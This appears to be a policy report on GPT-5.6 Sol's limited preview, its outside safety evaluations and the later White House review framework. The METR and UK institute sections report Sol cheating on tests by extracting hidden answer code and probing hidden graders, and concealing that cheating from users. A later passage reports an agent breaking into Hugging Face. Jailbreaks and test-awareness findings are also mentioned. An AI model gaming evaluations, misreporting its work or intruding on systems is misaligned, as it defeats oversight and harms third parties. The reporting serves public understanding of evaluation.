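METR, a nonprofit research group, tested how well Sol could do long software tasks on its own. This matters for OpenAI's third area of severe risk, AI that improves itself, because a model that can finish long technical projects could take over more AI research. METR (2026) published its results on 26 June, so it must have had access before the preview began. OpenAI gave it the final model, a railfree version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

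METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

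Sol often cheated on METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

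Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 percent and its time horizon is probably under eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent and the horizon is longer than eight hours. Discarding the four cheating attempts gives a rate of 67 percent, but based on six attempts instead of ten.

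With Sol, the choice made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, although the test contains no task that long. When a model appears to succeed on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate from shorter ones to estimate the task length at which the model would fail half the time. METR considers its tests unreliable in that range. Discarding the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

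METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI itself rated Sol below High, a lower threshold than Critical.

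The evaluation was not fully independent. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. According to METR, the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

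METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and that OpenAI noticed such incidents in its own use and told METR about them. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### The other evaluators and the two system cards

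OpenAI's July system card includes more outside testing than the June one:

| Evaluator | What it tested | Card of 26 June | Card of 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Help with biological misuse | Yes | Yes |
| METR | Long software tasks and AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Deception, scheming and sabotage | Yes | Yes |
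| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, sabotage, ease of monitoring, safeguards | No | Yes |
| Four unnamed private organizations | Safeguards | No | Yes |

Apollo Research found no evidence that Sol was substantially more likely than earlier models to scheme in catastrophic ways. Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the lower rate could mean Sol was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was harder to see.

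Some of the new material in the July card comes from tests that began before the preview. OpenAI gave the four private organizations access on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and they tested for over a month. OpenAI gives no dates for the UK AI Security Institute's work, which may also have started before 26 June and finished too late for the first card.

The British institute is part of a foreign government, and officials in Washington had reportedly excluded some foreign companies from the partner list. If the institute had access during the preview, evaluators were probably subject to different rules from the partner companies. OpenAI has not said whether it also gave the US government the evaluators' names.

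The institute found a larger improvement in hacking over GPT-5.5 than Irregular had. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck may account for part of the difference. Neither model completed a second simulation with stronger defenses. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it to and it already had access to them. It noted that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulations.

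The British institute's results on cheating differed from METR's. Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of the institute's hacking tests, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. METR had pointed out that cheating rates can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so both findings may be right. The institute also found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research on its own initiative. But Sol sometimes described a strategy as cheating in its reasoning and then played it down or left it out when reporting to the user. Monitors with access to Sol's reasoning were therefore much more reliable than those with access only to its actions.

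The safeguard tests give the strongest reason to doubt that the preview had settled the government's concerns. OpenAI said that before the general release it had addressed everything the four private organizations found. But the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI reported that it had worked to reproduce and fix those jailbreaks, but that the institute expected further testing to uncover similar weaknesses. The institute and the private organizations had seen more of the safeguards' inner workings than a real attacker would, which made weaknesses easier to find.

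OpenAI also changed one of its claims about hacking. In June, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them "in real attacks". In the corresponding passage in July, it wrote that they were better at this than at "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The narrower wording fits the British results better, since Sol had completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended network. But OpenAI kept the older wording in the card's introduction and gave no reason for the change.

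In the June card, OpenAI had called its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". By 9 July, it considered them sufficient for general availability.

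## The end of the preview and the launches that followed

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. On the evening of Tuesday 7 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would release the models to the public on Thursday, and it did. A White House official denied that the administration had given permission. In September, OpenAI again gave a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organizations first. By then the government had a framework for such launches, but the White House would not publish it.

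### From about 20 organizations to everyone

OpenAI executives said on 26 June that they expected to add more companies the following week, including some from other countries. It is unclear whether they did, because neither an announcement of new partners from that week nor a new total has surfaced.

The first recorded expansion of the preview came on 7 July, when OpenAI wrote in its post about the release date that it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, an article from Cyprus that draws on Reuters, took this to mean that OpenAI was opening the limited preview to users in other countries. That is the most likely reading, but OpenAI did not say how many organizations it was adding.

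A company that joined that evening got the model about two days before the public, compared with 13 days for a partner admitted at the start. "About 20" therefore describes the group on 26 June better than the group on 8 July. The late expansion may also explain how the investor Matt Shumer apparently had the model on 8 July.

OpenAI's help page did not mention partners' nationality. It warned that access might fail if a connection appeared to come from an "unsupported country or region", and advised users to turn off any VPN. This looks like a general rule about where OpenAI's products work, since it concerned the user's location, not the company's owners.

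Notebookcheck (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 became available on 9 July in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In ChatGPT, only subscribers on the Plus plan or above could choose Sol. Individual programmers, who could not have joined the preview, could now pay to use it. OpenAI did not answer Nextgov's question about whether it had changed the models themselves since June, so the public may have received a slightly different Sol from the one the partners had used.

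### "No such permission is required or granted"

Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", citing one source familiar with the situation. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and take part in government tests and meetings voluntarily. The official pointed to the 2 June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing under its terms.

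Other outlets mostly repeated the source's account but disagreed about who had given the approval. Politis named the Commerce Department and Holmberg named the White House, though both cited Axios, whose source had named only the Trump administration. The Next Web also wrote that Commerce had "signed off". Most reports of an approval therefore come from one unnamed person, and it is unclear which office, if any, gave it.

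The source and the official may have been describing the same events. On 26 June, OpenAI had said the government knew of its plans for a wider release and supported them, in Axios's words, "barring any concerns in the additional testing period". Under that arrangement, officials only had to finish testing without objecting. Someone involved could reasonably call that a green light, while a White House official could truthfully say that nobody had granted permission. The official also had reason to insist on this, because an approval would have looked like the licensing system that the order disclaims.

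If the official was right, the list of about 20 organizations was legally OpenAI's own. Officials could comment on the names, but OpenAI could have added another company without asking, and a company left off the list had no government decision to challenge. Anthropic's position was different because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued an official letter, backed by the threat of penalties, listing the institutions that could use Mythos 5.

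OpenAI suggested that the choice was not entirely its own. On launch day, Sam Altman wrote on X that GPT-5.6 was starting "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on", according to SmarterX's *The U.S. Government Now Controls Who Gets GPT-5.6 Access*. He added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." His comments were much blunter than OpenAI's announcement.

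"Picking" is probably too strong, since OpenAI's executives said the names came from the company. But Altman would have had little to complain about if officials had only given advice. The White House official did not directly contradict Altman, because the quoted remarks are about the July release and do not mention the June list. Both accounts can be true if officials had no legal power over the list but OpenAI followed their wishes anyway.

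### Arguments over giving a few firms first access

Altman did not object to a preview in principle, and wrote that a required period for extended red teaming "is not a bad idea". The Japanese gihyo.jp article *OpenAI⁠GPT-5.6ファミリーを限定プレビュー* (2026) adds that he wanted a predictable framework for future releases.

A slow start makes sense for a model with Sol's hacking skills, since OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use it. If a safeguard fails while only about 20 known customers have access, the company can trace the account and fix the fault before a public release, when attackers might find it first.

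Vetted customers are a poor test of safeguards against misuse, because few of them will attempt any. Their use can show whether the safeguards interrupt legitimate work, but OpenAI never published any such results. The attacks on the safeguards came mainly from outside evaluators and OpenAI's own automated tests. Both kinds of testing could have continued without a government-reviewed customer list.

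The two-week preview was also probably too short. The UK AI Security Institute expected more testing to uncover further jailbreaks. A supporter of restricted access could therefore argue for a longer preview. A critic could reply that no realistic delay would have removed every jailbreak, so users were waiting for a level of safety that the preview could not provide.

OpenAI objected mainly that the process kept its best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Anthropic, by contrast, had cited defenders' needs to justify restricting Mythos Preview.

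Which argument is stronger depends on who is on the list. Suppose a company that makes a popular web browser gets a model two weeks early and fixes ten serious flaws. Its users are safer when the model reaches the public. If its place goes to a company that makes presentation software, the browser maker has to wait the two weeks and gets no head start. OpenAI's June group had only about 20 places, so most defenders would have had to wait even if every place had gone to a defender. The delay hurt vetted security professionals less than it might have, because they could still use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

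Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, which publishes research on business use of AI, warned that only the government and a very small group of businesses had the most powerful models. He argued that this created a new supply risk for other companies, which could not predict when or whether they would get the best tools.

The direct savings from 13 days of early access were probably modest. If Sol cut token use by a quarter, a company spending $100,000 a month on tokens would have saved about $11,000. Companies that sell AI products had more to gain, because they could adapt their software before competitors saw the model. OpenAI had given nearly 200 companies the same kind of advantage with GPT-5.5, and nobody treated that as a public issue, but in June the group was much smaller and the government had a say in who joined it.

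Roetzer also said the potential for insider trading and self-dealing by officials "becomes massive" when a few people control the timing of a release and access to it. He noted that White House staff had been warned in March not to use nonpublic information to bet on prediction markets, but he gave no example of an official profiting from GPT-5.6. Publishing the partners' names would not have removed the risk, because officials would still have known the release date before investors did.

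Roetzer thought the government should have some role. He compared the labs to a private company building an atomic bomb in the 1940s and asked how a government could avoid taking some control of such a technology. SmarterX called the analogy imperfect because AI can also do enormous good. Roetzer also thought control could go only so far, since China could take the lead if the American public received only models a generation or two old.

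Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticized the June arrangement as informal licensing, proposed regulating the AI labs instead of individual models. Officials would then have less reason to negotiate a customer list for each launch.

### The framework finished in August

No one could settle these arguments while the criteria for choosing partners were secret. The voluntary framework due by 1 August might have supplied some of those criteria. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the document should specify which trusted partners would have early access to models. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

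On 4 August, officials went over it with representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Axios later reported that officials did not let the representatives scan or photograph the final document, so the companies were essentially relying on memory.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios some of what it contains:

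- A covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition.
- Open models, which anyone can download, are excluded.
- During the government's review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

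Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. That would make the government's tests more relevant to what customers receive, but it would leave companies less time to fix serious problems before a planned launch.

The parts of the framework reported so far do not explain how to choose the first customers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify. In September, Axios' sources still did not know how companies should approach the government, who would review the models, or exactly which models were covered. One source said officials were basically telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

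The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The official who confirmed its completion said that some material was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order requires a classified process for testing cyber capabilities, and there are plausible reasons for secrecy. For example, a developer could keep its model just below a published threshold, and hackers who want the model could target early partners if they were named. Neither reason would prevent the government from publishing general criteria for choosing partners.

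People who otherwise want very different policies criticized the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors enforceable rules for advanced AI, said the framework was "not a handshake deal with tech companies" but a rulebook for protecting the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

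Semafor also reported a worry in the industry that companies not briefed by officials might decline to submit their models because they knew too little about the process. The framework, which was meant to be voluntary, would then work mainly for the large labs that had helped to shape it.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for its criteria for evaluating models and its reasons for restricting Anthropic. Gao reports that they wanted clear rules set by law instead of changing instructions from the administration. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement to Gao as a system of "soft compliance". She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. The White House had insisted in July that testing was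 voluntary, and under the order it is, but Anthropic's experience in June gives companies good reason to doubt that they could safely refuse.

The large labs wanted different replacements, according to Gao. OpenAI favored a single national standard passed by Congress. Google proposed an independent body, supported by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Anthropic went furthest, supporting mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, although the government had just forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Anthropic apparently objected more to how the government had used its power in June than to the power itself.

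### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It had submitted the model for government review under the framework, which Fortune (2026) described as "loosely defined". The launch came about a month after the White House meeting, just long enough for a full 30-day review, but it is unclear how long the review took.

Astra went first to a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was starting with businesses so they could address vulnerabilities. OpenAI, which had complained in June that the preview kept its best model from defenders, was now using defenders' needs as a reason to limit access, as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

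OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the limited start. A spokesperson told Fortune that it would give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". This makes it harder to tell how much of the delay was for security.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 26 June | 3 September |
| First users | About 20 trusted partners | A limited set of organizations in Daybreak Access |
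| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| ExploitBench score | 73.5% | 100% |
| Wider release | Promised "in the coming weeks", began after 13 days | Promised "in the coming days" |
| Government's reported role | Requested the limit, commented on names, tested the model | Reviewed the model before launch |

OpenAI promised a shorter wait for Astra than for Sol, even though Astra was the more dangerous model, possibly because the government reviewed Astra before the launch but was still testing GPT-5.6 during the preview. OpenAI also said it would keep Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, so the public would get the model without some of the abilities that most worried officials.

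It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the government the names of the Daybreak organizations, as it had with the June partners. It may have, since the 2 June order encourages developers and officials to choose early partners together. But OpenAI started with members of its own program, which suggests it had more control over who got access first than it had in June. If officials only reviewed the model and let OpenAI choose the customers, the arrangement was close to the one Altman had said he could accept.

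OpenAI had already delayed Astra to add safeguards after one of its AI agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face in July. It increased monitoring and further isolated its training environments, Fortune reported, though some critics considered the new monitoring insufficient. According to Gao, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Limiting early access to a few customers does not prevent these accidents, because they happen before any customer has the model. Axios' sources said the August framework had no process for companies to report such accidents publicly.

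On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, described it as built to keep vulnerability research "in scope", security testers' term for staying within systems they have permission to examine. OpenAI had taken the same approach in April, when it paired a general model with a specialized one for defenders.
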